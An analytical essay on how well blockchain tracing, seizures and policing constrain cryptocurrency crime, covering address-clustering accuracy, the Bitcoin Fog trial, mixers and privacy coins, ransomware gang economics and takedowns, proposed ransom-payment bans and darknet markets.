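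Researchers were already grouping Bitcoin addresses that funded the same transaction in 2011. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues added a new rule for identifying the address that receives a payment's change, and a systematic way of putting names to the groups. They made 344 transactions with Bitcoin businesses, depositing money, gambling and buying goods such as coffee, and noted the addresses each business used. They also kept a wallet at Silk Road, then the best-known online drug market, but bought nothing there.

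These transactions identified 1,070 addresses directly. Grouping addresses extended the names to more than 1.8 million of them, about 15% of the 12 million that had appeared on the blockchain by April 2013.

Their rule treated an address as change only if it was the one address in the payment that had never received money before. It skipped newly mined coins and any payment that returned money to an address it came from. To estimate how often the rule failed, the researchers checked whether these supposedly one-time addresses later received money again, and 13% did. Many of these were not errors, because a popular gambling site sent winnings back to the address that had placed the bet. Allowing for that reduced the estimated error rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address reduced it to 0.17%.

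Even so, the software merged Silk Road, the exchange Mt. Gox and several other businesses into a single group of 1.6 million addresses, as if they had one owner. A tiny error rate per address can cause very large grouping errors, because each false link joins two whole groups. The researchers tightened the rule again and removed some of the remaining errors by hand. Their test couldn't catch a mislabelled address that nobody used again, so the real error rate was probably higher than they measured.

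They then followed the money from seven thefts and found that some of it reached exchanges in six of the cases. One thief took 3,171 bitcoin from a gambling site in April 2012, left them alone for eleven months and started moving them when the price soared. About 374 of them, or 12%, went to exchanges that could have told the police whose accounts received them. In the seventh case, most of the stolen coins had never moved.

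Meiklejohn and colleagues had no subpoena power, so they could only show where an investigator might ask for a user's name. They saw little chance of confidently following thieves who used the more elaborate methods. They also acknowledged that criminals could deliberately defeat the change rule, though none of those they studied seemed to have tried.

### How accurate is clustering?

Address clustering works largely because of users' habits. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) points to people who reuse addresses and combine coins when they don't need to. A person with better habits is harder to trace, so investigators can't infer much about any one suspect from an average accuracy figure.

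To measure accuracy, researchers need some wallets whose addresses they already know in full. An early team correctly classified 40% of users in a simulated Bitcoin economy. Jonas Nick, a student in Zurich, ran a better test in 2015, using a privacy flaw in some lightweight wallet software to obtain the addresses of more than 37,000 real wallets. Starting from one address, he found on average about 69% of the addresses in the same wallet by grouping addresses that were spent together. The missed addresses make tracing harder for the police but do not implicate innocent people.

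Wrongly adding somebody's address to a group is more serious, and it mostly comes from guesses about which address received the change. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) reported that researchers had no reliable data for testing those guesses and often just checked whether the resulting groups seemed sensible. The paper built a test set from payments whose change became obvious later, when the owner spent it together with other coins. It then used the set to compare rules for identifying change and to develop ways of preventing huge false groups. But the test set leaves out people who never reveal their change this way, and theirs is the hardest to identify.

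Commercial tracing tools use more information than academics have, including leaked data, court documents and exchange records, so they may well be more accurate. Outsiders have had few chances to check this, and the best-known one came in a criminal trial.

### The Bitcoin Fog case

Roman Sterlingov stood trial in Washington in 2024 on charges of running Bitcoin Fog, one of the earliest mixers. Prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, a tracing program made by Chainalysis, which had assigned more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer. The defence called Reactor junk science and said it had no peer review and no known error rate.

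Judge Randolph Moss agreed, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), that some of Reactor's methods had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors. He admitted the evidence anyway, noting that anyone with a pencil, paper and several hours could check many of the groupings against the public blockchain. That is a good answer for addresses whose funds someone spent together, but it works less well for Reactor's other methods, which look for patterns peculiar to particular services or rely on information from outside the blockchain.

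*Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the checks that persuaded the judge. An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' answers to subpoenas consistently matched Reactor's labels. A defendant cooperating with the government reviewed a set of grouped addresses, and Reactor was right about 99.9146% of them. Reactor also gave the right result for undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog, and a competitor's software produced similar though not identical groups. Sterlingov confirmed that Reactor had correctly linked his accounts to the mixer.

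The 99.9146% figure means about one mistake in 1,170 addresses, or around 770 in a group of 900,000. This is strong evidence that Reactor did not produce a giant false group in that instance, but it comes from one review, and a service that operates differently might be harder to group. The subpoena checks cover only the leads that investigators chose to follow.

Since 2023, notes to the federal evidence rules have advised that judges should receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*. Chainalysis could presumably produce one by recording how often exchanges contradict its labels. Instead, it resisted requests for its source code, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial*. The court let Sterlingov's lawyers, but not Sterlingov himself,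 see the detailed methods because each disclosure could help mixers avoid detection, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction also leaves the people best placed to find mistakes with less information.

The defence had planned to call an expert from CipherTrace, a tracing firm owned by Mastercard. She had written a 41-page report calling Chainalysis's labels "unverifiable". Fortune (2024) reports that Mastercard then withdrew her testimony, telling the court that the data she had relied on was also unverifiable. The withdrawal damaged the defence, but the reason for it also weakens confidence in the tracing industry.

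The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. Even perfect grouping would have shown only which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog, and his lawyers maintained that nothing showed he had run it. To link him to the mixer, prosecutors used forum posts, network addresses, material found in his possession and older tracing work, including a 2011 payment for the mixer's web address that investigators traced to an exchange account in his name. His appeal was mainly about whether Washington was the right place to try him, according to The Rage, a publication that covers financial privacy. The appeals court heard the case in May 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). It later upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

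Police more often use tracing to get a search warrant, which requires much less certainty than a conviction. A magistrate in the same court considered whether tracing software was reliable enough to justify searching several email accounts, and granted the warrant (Faruqui, 2022, *In re Search Multiple Email Accounts Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703*). Searching on a wrong lead still invades somebody's privacy, but the search may reveal the mistake.

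### Why the crime totals keep changing

Chainalysis uses the same labels to estimate how much cryptocurrency goes to criminals. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it put the total for 2024 at $40.9 billion. The company calls this a lower bound because it counts only money received by addresses it has so far identified as illicit. As it identifies more addresses, it adds the money they received in the past to its estimates for earlier years. Its estimate for 2023, for example, rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion in twelve months.

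These revisions can reverse a trend. The first estimate for 2024 is 11% below the revised figure for 2023 but 69% above the first estimate for 2023. Chainalysis expected the 2024 total to pass $51 billion within a year, based on the average size of past revisions. Neither comparison is really sound, because the company also changed its method and began including some addresses that it only suspects. The total is therefore a lower bound only if those suspicions are mostly right.

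Some crime is missing from the totals for other reasons. A drug gang that sells for cash and stores its profits in bitcoin looks like any other customer, so the totals generally leave it out. They also leave out Monero. Frauds can be added to the totals years late. Chainalysis added $8.7 billion to its figure for 2022 after a jury convicted the head of the exchange FTX. Because of these gaps, Chainalysis's estimate that crime made up 0.14% of cryptocurrency transactions in 2024 is probably too low, and the company expected to raise it.

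Chainalysis sells its software to police forces, banks and exchanges, so it has an interest both in a large total, which makes tracing software look necessary, and in a small share, which suits the exchanges by making cryptocurrency look respectable. It is unclear which way this would bias the estimates, and outsiders can't recalculate them without the company's private list of labelled addresses. The jump to $154 billion in 2025 is even less useful for judging small groups, because Chainalysis attributes most of it to sanctioned entities, some of which serve governments.

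### Mixers, privacy coins and bridges

A mixer protects its users only if it has enough of them. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tried some early mixers, one stole their money and another twice returned their own coins, presumably because it had no other customers. They doubted that any mixer at the time could handle thousands of stolen bitcoins.

Later mixers were much bigger, but many had an operator whom police could arrest and servers they could seize. Coinjoin, another kind of mixing, combines payments from several people into one transaction. This undermines the assumption that addresses spent from in the same transaction belong to the same person. Tracing companies have learned to recognise such transactions, which stops their software from attributing strangers' addresses to one owner but doesn't reveal who paid whom.

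Ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' computers and demand payment, used to send 10–15% of their money through mixers in a typical quarter. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that this share fell substantially in 2024 and credits arrests and sanctions, including those on Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts. The US Treasury lifted the Tornado Cash sanctions in 2025 after losing in court. The gangs moved more of their money between blockchains instead. They still sent 39% of their money to centralised exchanges, slightly more than their average since 2020, and left unusually large sums in their own wallets. Chainalysis, which published the report, thinks they had become unsure where they could safely cash out. If so, enforcement made their money harder to use even where it recovered nothing.

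Monero has held up better than mixers, though it was weak at first. Each Monero payment mixes the coin being spent with decoys taken from other people's transactions. In 2018 Malte Möser and colleagues showed that an observer could rule out every decoy in about 62% of older payments that had them, and could guess the real coin 80% of the time because it was usually the newest. Monero's developers had already fixed part of this, and they went on to require more decoys and choose them better. In 2020 the US tax authority offered contractors up to $625,000 for tools to trace Monero. Finnish police said in 2024 that they had followed Monero payments in an extortion case, but they didn't disclose how, so it is hard to tell whether they broke the currency's protection or matched the money going in with the money coming out.

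Zcash makes privacy optional, and for years most users didn't choose it. A 2018 study led by George Kappos found that people moved coins in and out of the private part of the system in recognisable patterns. Applying simple rules based on those patterns shrank the group of users among whom someone could hide by about 69%.

To use a privacy coin such as Monero, offenders also have to buy it and later sell it, and several large exchanges have stopped listing it. In April 2025 a thief took bitcoin worth about $330 million from an elderly American and began converting it to Monero. The purchases pushed Monero's price up by around 50% within hours, and people watching the market noticed. Converting a few thousand dollars would have attracted no attention. Monero therefore probably protects offenders moving small sums better than those moving large ones, at least while so few people trade it.

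A bridge is a service that takes in tokens on one blockchain and releases equivalent tokens on another. The trail on the first blockchain stops there, but both halves of the transfer are usually public, so an investigator can match them by amount and time. Tracing software now does much of this automatically. Machine learning may also help, though Allen and colleagues find that it works best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Bridges slow tracing more than they prevent it, but a delay of a few hours may let a thief reach an exchange before anyone warns it.

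Combining several of these tools is more effective. North Korean hackers robbed the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In March, its chief executive said that about 89% of the stolen money was still traceable. By late April he put it at about 69%, with 28% untraceable and less than 4% frozen. Although the thieves were state hackers, the case gives an idea of how fast stolen money can become untraceable, and of how much traceable money nobody can seize.

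### Taking the money

To seize cryptocurrency, the state needs the private keys or the help of a company that controls the coins, such as an exchange that holds its customers' keys or the issuer of a stablecoin. Companies have sometimes acted without a court order. In 2013 a thief stole 923 bitcoin from a group of miners and moved them into a wallet run by a company called Strongcoin. When the thief tried to withdraw the coins, Strongcoin intercepted them and returned them to the miners.

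The largest seizures have mostly involved keys.

| Case | Amount | How the authorities got control | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex theft, seizure in 2022 | About 94,600 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion | Keys in a file in the thief's online storage | US agents arrested a married couple; both went to prison |
| Prince Group, 2025 | About 127,000 bitcoin, then worth $15 billion | The US government had the coins; prosecutors didn't say how | Cambodia sent the chairman to China in 2026 |
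| Investment fraud, freeze in 2023 | About $225 million in the stablecoin USDT | The issuer, Tether, froze the tokens | The freeze did not depend on an arrest |

Ilya Lichtenstein took about 119,750 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Investigators followed some of the money through AlphaBay, a darknet market that police had since closed, to exchange accounts that he and his wife, Heather Morgan, controlled. That gave them grounds to search his online storage, where they found and decrypted a file containing the keys to about 2,000 addresses. Tracing identified the couple, but agents were able to seize most of the coins in a single operation because he had chosen to keep the keys online.

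The stolen bitcoin was worth $72 million in 2016. Agents recovered 79% of it in that operation, which would have been worth about $57 million at the 2016 price, so nearly all of the $3.6 billion seizure value came from the rise in bitcoin's price. Seizure totals in dollars therefore reflect market prices as much as police performance.

The blockchain's permanent record helped investigators here, as it did with James Zhong, who took more than 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road in 2012. Agents found them nine years later in his house in Georgia, some of them on a small computer hidden in a popcorn tin. Both Lichtenstein and Zhong lived within reach of American police, and neither had a government to protect him.

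American prosecutors accuse Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, of running compounds where captive workers defrauded people around the world. When they asked a court in October 2025 to confiscate the 127,000 bitcoin, the government already held the coins. Chen had held the keys to the wallets himself, so no exchange could have handed the coins over. Blockchain analysts matched them to coins that somebody drained in December 2020 from a bitcoin-mining business linked to Chen, apparently by guessing the weak keys its software produced. A Chinese government agency has accused the United States of that theft. Until somebody explains how the US government got the keys, the case can't show that police have a method they could use again.

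Some offenders keep their keys secret even after the police catch them. Prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten said in 2021 that they had seized a wallet with more than 1,700 bitcoin, worth over €50 million, from a man who had secretly used other people's computers to mine it. He served his sentence of more than two years and never revealed the password. The state could imprison him and try to stop him from spending the bitcoin, but it couldn't take it. In Becker's model, his penalty *f* was much smaller than it would have been if the money had been in a bank.

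The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze tokens without knowing the holder's password. In the $225 million case, Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, froze tokens that had come from victims of fake investment schemes. It did this in 2023 at the request of American authorities, and prosecutors applied to confiscate the tokens in 2025. A freeze alone only stops the thief from using the money, but an issuer can also cancel frozen tokens and create new ones for the government, which gives victims a chance of getting something back.

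Stablecoin issuers differ in how readily they freeze funds. AMLBot, which sells compliance software, counted about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether from 2023 to 2025 and $109 million frozen by Circle. Circle issues the second-largest stablecoin and generally waits for a legal order. Its coin is also more popular with regulated American companies, so part of the difference may come from who uses each coin. AMLBot also found that delays between Tether ordering a freeze and the freeze taking effect had allowed owners to move about $78 million since 2017.

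Stablecoins' share of illicit transactions rose from 63% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, although *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* concludes that freezing can make them a poor tool for criminals. The small sums frozen may help explain the rise. By Chainalysis's count, illicit addresses received roughly $129 billion in stablecoins in 2025, and everything Tether froze in three years equals about 2.5% of that. The share of illicit money frozen is actually higher, because the $129 billion includes repeated transfers of the same money.

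Seizing even a few percent would compare well with the rate for ordinary money. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union finally confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. An offender who holds stablecoins may therefore run a greater risk of losing their money than one who keeps cash in a safe, although frozen tokens count as confiscated only after a court process.

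## Has ransomware given small groups lasting power to extort?

Stablecoin freezes have little effect on ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and nearly always demand bitcoin to unlock them. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counted 4,194 incidents in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) and found that 97% of the payments were in bitcoin.

Ransomware fits the thesis of May, Davidson and Rees-Mogg better than any other crime. A few dozen people can shut down a hospital or a pipeline in a country they have never visited and collect millions of dollars without meeting anyone.

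Ransomware existed before cryptocurrency, but collecting the money was hard. In 1989 the American biologist Joseph Popp mailed thousands of floppy disks with a program that locked users' computers and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. Police soon arrested him. Ransomware raised little money even in bitcoin's early years. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) cites research that found less than $13 million in payments to 15 kinds of ransomware between 2013 and 2017. Worldwide payments in 2023 were nearly a hundred times that, though the 2023 figure covers many more gangs.

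### Developers, affiliates and brokers

Most large gangs divide the work. Developers write the software and run the websites where victims negotiate and pay. Affiliates break into a victim's network, copy the files and lock them. Affiliates often buy access from brokers, who sell stolen passwords and other ways into company networks. The average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the company Darkweb IQ in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to a glut of stolen passwords, automation and AI tools.

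The developer and the affiliate share each ransom. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, studied a leaked database from LockBit, once the most active of these operations, and traced the ransoms on the blockchain. In most cases, 19–20% went to an address belonging to LockBit's administrators, and the affiliate presumably got the rest. The administrators could leave the break-ins to affiliates, who didn't need to write any code and could join as beginners for $777.

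The arrangement allows people with modest skills to attack large companies, but it brings back the problem of relying on helpers. The developer's servers hold records on every affiliate, and affiliates have to trust a developer they have never met. May expected strangers to rely on online reputations, and ransomware brands work in roughly that way, since a gang has to convince its affiliates that it will pay them and its victims that it will keep its word.

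At first, ransomware gangs sold only the key that unlocked the files, so a company with good backups could refuse to pay. From about 2019 they practiced double extortion by also copying the files and threatening to publish them on a leak site, a web page that names victims who haven't paid. Some gangs now steal files without locking them. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes one such gang in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). It mostly steals data from cloud services and tricks staff over the phone.

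Stealing data without locking it is quicker and cheaper, but the gang can then offer the victim only a promise to delete its copy, which nobody can verify. When files are locked, the victim can test the key by asking the gang to unlock a few samples, and LockBit had standard instructions for doing this.

### What the gangs earn

Chainalysis estimates that the ransomware payments it could trace peaked at over $1.2 billion in 2023, then fell to about $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. The company usually revises its totals upwards. Its estimate for 2024 started at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, which would mean payments didn't fall that year.

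The drop in 2024 is more certain, because it also appears in reports that American financial institutions have to file with FinCEN. Payments in these reports fell by a third, from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, while the number of incidents barely changed (1,512 and 1,476). FinCEN warns that such reports can include attempted payments and miss other payments. That may be why its American total for 2024 is so close to Chainalysis's total for the whole world.

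Ransomware income has fallen before and recovered. Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down* quotes Chainalysis, which reported a drop from $765.6 million in 2021 to $456.8 million in 2022 and called the trend clear even though its totals were incomplete. Income then rose to a record in 2023.

Claimed attacks, meaning victims named on leak sites, rose by 50% in 2025, while ransomware income fell by about 8%, from $892 million to $820 million. Income per claimed victim therefore fell by about 39%. If the 2025 total eventually reaches $900 million, the fall will be about 33%.

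But a company that pays quickly may never appear on a leak site, and gangs often remove those that pay later, so counts of claimed victims are incomplete. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies a year and name every one that refuses to pay. If 600 pay one year and only 400 the next, claimed attacks rise by 50%, from 400 to 600, while the number of actual attacks stays the same. If the whole rise in claimed attacks in 2025 came from fewer companies paying, income per actual victim would have fallen by only 8%. The true fall was probably somewhere between 8% and 39%.

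Researchers can estimate the number of hidden victims by comparing lists. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) does this for Dutch businesses, using police reports, an incident-response company's cases and leak sites. For example, with just two lists, suppose the police know of 100 victims, leak sites name 50, and ten are on both. The police therefore know of one in five victims on leak sites. If they know of the same share of all victims, the total is 500. The estimate will be wrong if being on one list makes a victim more or less likely to be on the other, which is a good reason to use a third list.

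### How many victims pay?

The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's payment rate for 2025 as 28%, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives 29%. That difference matters less than Chainalysis's own caveat that the rate had "potentially" reached a low of 28%. The company's earlier rates were 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The rate fell 15 points in two years and then 36 in one, and the change may be partly due to how victims were counted. The security company Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites, which makes it look as though more victims are refusing to pay.

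Other sources cover different victims. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports on negotiations handled by the security company GuidePoint. Sophos (2026), another security company, surveyed organisations that had been attacked. Tom Meurs of the University of Twente led a study of Dutch police and incident-response cases, which The Record covered.

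| Source | Period | Victims covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Worldwide estimate | "Potentially" 28% |
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | Third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | Organisations whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |
| Meurs's study, in The Record | 2019–2022 | 430 victims | 28% |

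The Dutch figure shows that low payment rates are not entirely new. Sophos's 48% payment rate is close to its four-year average of 50%, so victims with locked files may be nearly as willing to pay as before. If so, much of the fall reported elsewhere comes from attacks that only steal data.

GuidePoint's own cases show a change, but the sample is very small. About six of its 29 clients paid, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. Two more payers would have raised the share from about 21% to 28%. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average across all cases, including those where the client paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. GuidePoint's clients tend to have suffered severe attacks, and many have insurance, so they are probably more likely to pay than most victims.

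GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, 75% more than a year earlier, and a record 112 active groups. Coveware found that the median payment in its cases rose 167% in three months to $400,000, while the average fell 45% to about $1 million. The typical payment was therefore larger, but the largest payments became fewer or smaller. Both figures vary widely from quarter to quarter and describe victims large enough to hire a negotiator. Chainalysis's median for 2025, which includes many small victims, was under $60,000.

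### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the federal government declared an emergency in 17 states. Colonial paid about 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million.

A month later, the Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the bitcoins. Investigators had followed them across the blockchain to an address whose private key the FBI held, though officials didn't explain how the FBI had got it. The seizure came to 85% of the ransom, the share that the tracing company Elliptic believed was the affiliate's, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. The 15% that Elliptic thought belonged to DarkSide's developers was gone. Because the price of bitcoin had dropped, the recovered coins were worth $2.3 million, about half of what Colonial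 had paid.

The Colonial operation recovered money but left people from DarkSide free to start again under a new name. DarkSide announced its retirement soon after the attack, citing pressure from American law enforcement and its own financial success, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. A successor called BlackMatter appeared that summer. The FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers behind another gang, ALPHV, to DarkSide and BlackMatter. Of the ransoms reported to FinCEN for 2022–2024, ALPHV collected about $395 million, more than any other gang.

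The FBI disrupted ALPHV in December 2023. Two months later an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, and the company paid $22 million. ALPHV's operators apparently kept the affiliate's share, put a fake police notice on their site and vanished.

### LockBit

Police attacked LockBit's reputation as well as its servers. In February 2024, agencies led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over its systems in Operation Cronos and published their findings on LockBit's own leak site. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* describes them. Affiliates had prepared more than 7,000 attacks since June 2022. LockBit had not routinely deleted stolen data after victims paid, and some victims had bought decryption keys that didn't work. Of 194 affiliates, up to 114 had never received a ransom, even though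 they had paid to join and risked prison.

LockBit's leader had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. In May 2024 the authorities named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and American prosecutors charged him. They accused him and his affiliates of extorting over $500 million, according to BleepingComputer.

The agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73% and that the number of active affiliates dropped to 69. It was judging its own operation, but Castaño and colleagues also cite a Chainalysis finding that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%. They studied a LockBit database, stolen by an unknown hacker, that covers December 2024 to April 2025. LockBit had labelled 62 of its 75 users "newbie", and the addresses in its negotiation chats received only 6.8 bitcoin, roughly $600,000 at the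 time. The database may leave out LockBit's more successful affiliates, but the business it records was very small compared with LockBit's earlier one.

Many of LockBit's affiliates probably moved elsewhere. The leaked chats show that such moves are easy. One victim, attacked by a different gang, was puzzled to find himself negotiating with LockBit, and learned that the affiliate had switched gangs and taken the stolen data along. FinCEN's figures for the whole market show that incidents hardly fell in 2024, which also suggests that affiliates kept working. However, the takedown did make it harder to earn large sums. ALPHV and LockBit had been the top earners, and payments per reported incident fell by about 32% that year. The median payment fell by only 11%, so most of the loss must have come from the biggest ransoms.

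### Why did income fall?

Backups give victims an alternative to paying. A Dutch study of 481 attacks found that organisations with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay, according to GÉANT, the European research network. Some of that difference may come from other precautions those organisations took. Criminals also try to delete backups first, Meurs told Computer Weekly, and a backup doesn't stop a gang from publishing stolen files.

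Distrust better explains the fall in payments over stolen data. The gang CL0P has repeatedly found a flaw in a widely used program, stolen data from many of its users at once and demanded money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25% of victims paid in the first campaign in 2021, close to 20% in early 2023 and 2.5% in a much larger campaign a few months later. Coveware recorded no payments in 2024. In 2025 CL0P stole sensitive business data, and most victims couldn't tell what it had taken, yet very few would even negotiate. The figures come from Coveware's own cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the decline is very large.

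Victims had learned that even if they paid, they would have to notify regulators and customers, they might be sued, and the gang might keep the data and come back. Leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group gave them another reason to refuse, because the chats identified victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret. Some gangs still do well from data theft alone. GuidePoint puts the average traced payment to ShinyHunters in 2026 at about $600,000, and thinks customers' personal data puts more pressure on a company than engineering files do.

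Policing could explain the 2024 fall, since the timing fits and FinCEN mentions the actions against ALPHV and LockBit when describing it. Policing can't explain CL0P's results, which had collapsed before either action. Policing and distrust probably reinforce each other. A large gang that expects to keep operating has a reason to keep its promises. When police break it up, its affiliates join small, short-lived groups that have less reputation to lose, so victims have less reason to believe them.

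Sanctions make paying risky because it is illegal to pay anyone on a sanctions list. Negotiators and insurers are likely to refuse once the authorities have named a gang's leader. The risk of punishment seems low, though. Britain opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of its cyber sanctions only in 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). None of the available figures separates the effect of sanctions from that of police takedowns, which often happened at about the same time.

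Attacks keep increasing even though each brings in less. In Becker's terms, the gain *g* has fallen, but so has the cost *c*. The price of access fell by 69% in three years, and brokers received only about $14 million in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms. Access isn't a gang's only expense, and brokers have other customers, but ransoms could fall a long way before the business becomes unprofitable.

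Refusing to pay a ransom doesn't undo the damage. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), three times what all ransomware gangs together are known to have received that year. Small groups can still do enormous harm to large organisations, even though they now find it harder to profit from it.

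### Shelter in Russia

Most of the gangs that attack Britain with ransomware are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). They take care not to annoy the authorities there. LockBit's software checks a computer's language so that it can spare Russian ones. When affiliates hit two Russian-speaking victims anyway, LockBit's administrator offered them free keys and blamed an infiltrator. (The keys didn't work.)

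Russia can arrest these people when it wants to. In January 2022 it detained 14 alleged members of the REvil gang at the request of the United States. Cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and in 2025 a Russian court convicted four of the 14 and released them for time served. The United States has offered a $10 million reward for Khoroshev, but that is of little use while he stays in Russia. Travelling is riskier. Police arrested an alleged LockBit developer at France's request while he was on holiday, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*.

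Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers, lacks the shelter that the Russian gangs have, because many of its members live in Britain and the United States. Investigators linked it to the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, and British police arrested four people within three months. That September they arrested a 19-year-old Londoner, Thalha Jubair, whom American prosecutors accuse of taking part in attacks whose victims paid at least $115 million. The group had used much the same methods as the Russian gangs and had also taken its ransoms in cryptocurrency, but the police could arrest its members once they had identified them.

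So the long careers of Russian gangs are mostly evidence that one state can obstruct another's enforcement, and weaker evidence that small groups can escape states by themselves. Cryptocurrency still matters, because sheltered gangs need a way to get paid, and an American hospital company would struggle to send $22 million to a criminal in Russia through a bank. But a gang needs Russia only to leave it alone, not to fund or direct it, and other governments could do the same without giving up much.

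### Banning payments

If police can't reach the gangs, governments can try to stop the victims from paying. Each ransom helps fund the next attack, but a company deciding whether to pay has little reason to consider future victims. A ban would force the company to take them into account, but could leave it with longer disruption or permanent loss of data.

On December 3, 2026, the British government confirmed plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as schools, hospitals and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. It calls the ban the first of its kind, although North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public bodies to pay. The government intends to include the ban in the forthcoming National Security Bill.

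In Sophos's survey, 72% of local and state government organisations with encrypted data paid the ransom, more than in any other sector. If British public bodies behave the same way, the ban on ransom payments covers the victims most likely to pay. But a hospital that can't restore its systems may have to turn patients away when paying could have got it working sooner.

Other companies could still pay. An earlier proposal would have made them notify officials before paying, so that the government could block payments to sanctioned gangs. Martin reports that the new plan omits this requirement. Medium and large organisations would instead have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment afterwards, which should improve the statistics but won't stop the payments.

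A ban deters attackers only if they know about it and believe that victims will obey. Attackers can recognise a school or a hospital, but the government won't publish its list of critical infrastructure operators, for security reasons. A spokesperson didn't answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is on the list. If a fifth of the companies a gang might attack were on the list, and the gang couldn't tell which, its expected income from attacking any of them would fall by about a fifth. That would make British companies slightly less attractive targets overall, but it wouldn't give power stations extra protection. With a public list, gangs could avoid the power stations and attack companies that are still allowed to pay.

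## Do darknet market takedowns reduce illegal trade?

Unlike ransomware gangs, which can operate entirely from Russia, online drug sellers have to get parcels to their buyers. They therefore tend to live in or near the countries they supply, where police can arrest them. Since 2013 police have also closed many of the darknet markets, the hidden websites where these sellers find customers. Sales on these markets still totaled about $2.5 billion in 2025, mostly from drugs, according to an estimate in *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

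### Why strangers trust each other

Users can reach a darknet market only through special software, nearly always Tor. Tor wraps each message in layers of encryption and passes it through several computers, each of which knows only where the message just came from and where to send it next. The website also connects through Tor, so neither it nor its visitors learn the other's network address, and police can't simply look up where the server is. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, point out that the markets combined existing ways of hiding, Tor and bitcoin, with the format of eBay.

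A buyer picks a listing, pays in cryptocurrency and gives a postal address. The market holds the payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery or a deadline passes, then takes a commission and pays the seller the rest. A moderator settles disputes, and the buyer leaves a rating that later buyers can read.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest seller makes $40 profit on a $100 order. A seller who shipped nothing could keep the whole $100, but escrow prevents this by holding back the payment. Ratings help deter cheating that escrow may miss, such as diluting drugs. Diluting might save the seller $20, but a bad review that puts off even one later customer costs $40 in lost profit.

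Timothy May expected reputation to let anonymous strangers do business, and on darknet markets it does. But someone has to store the ratings and hold the money, which gives police a server, a wallet and an operator to look for.

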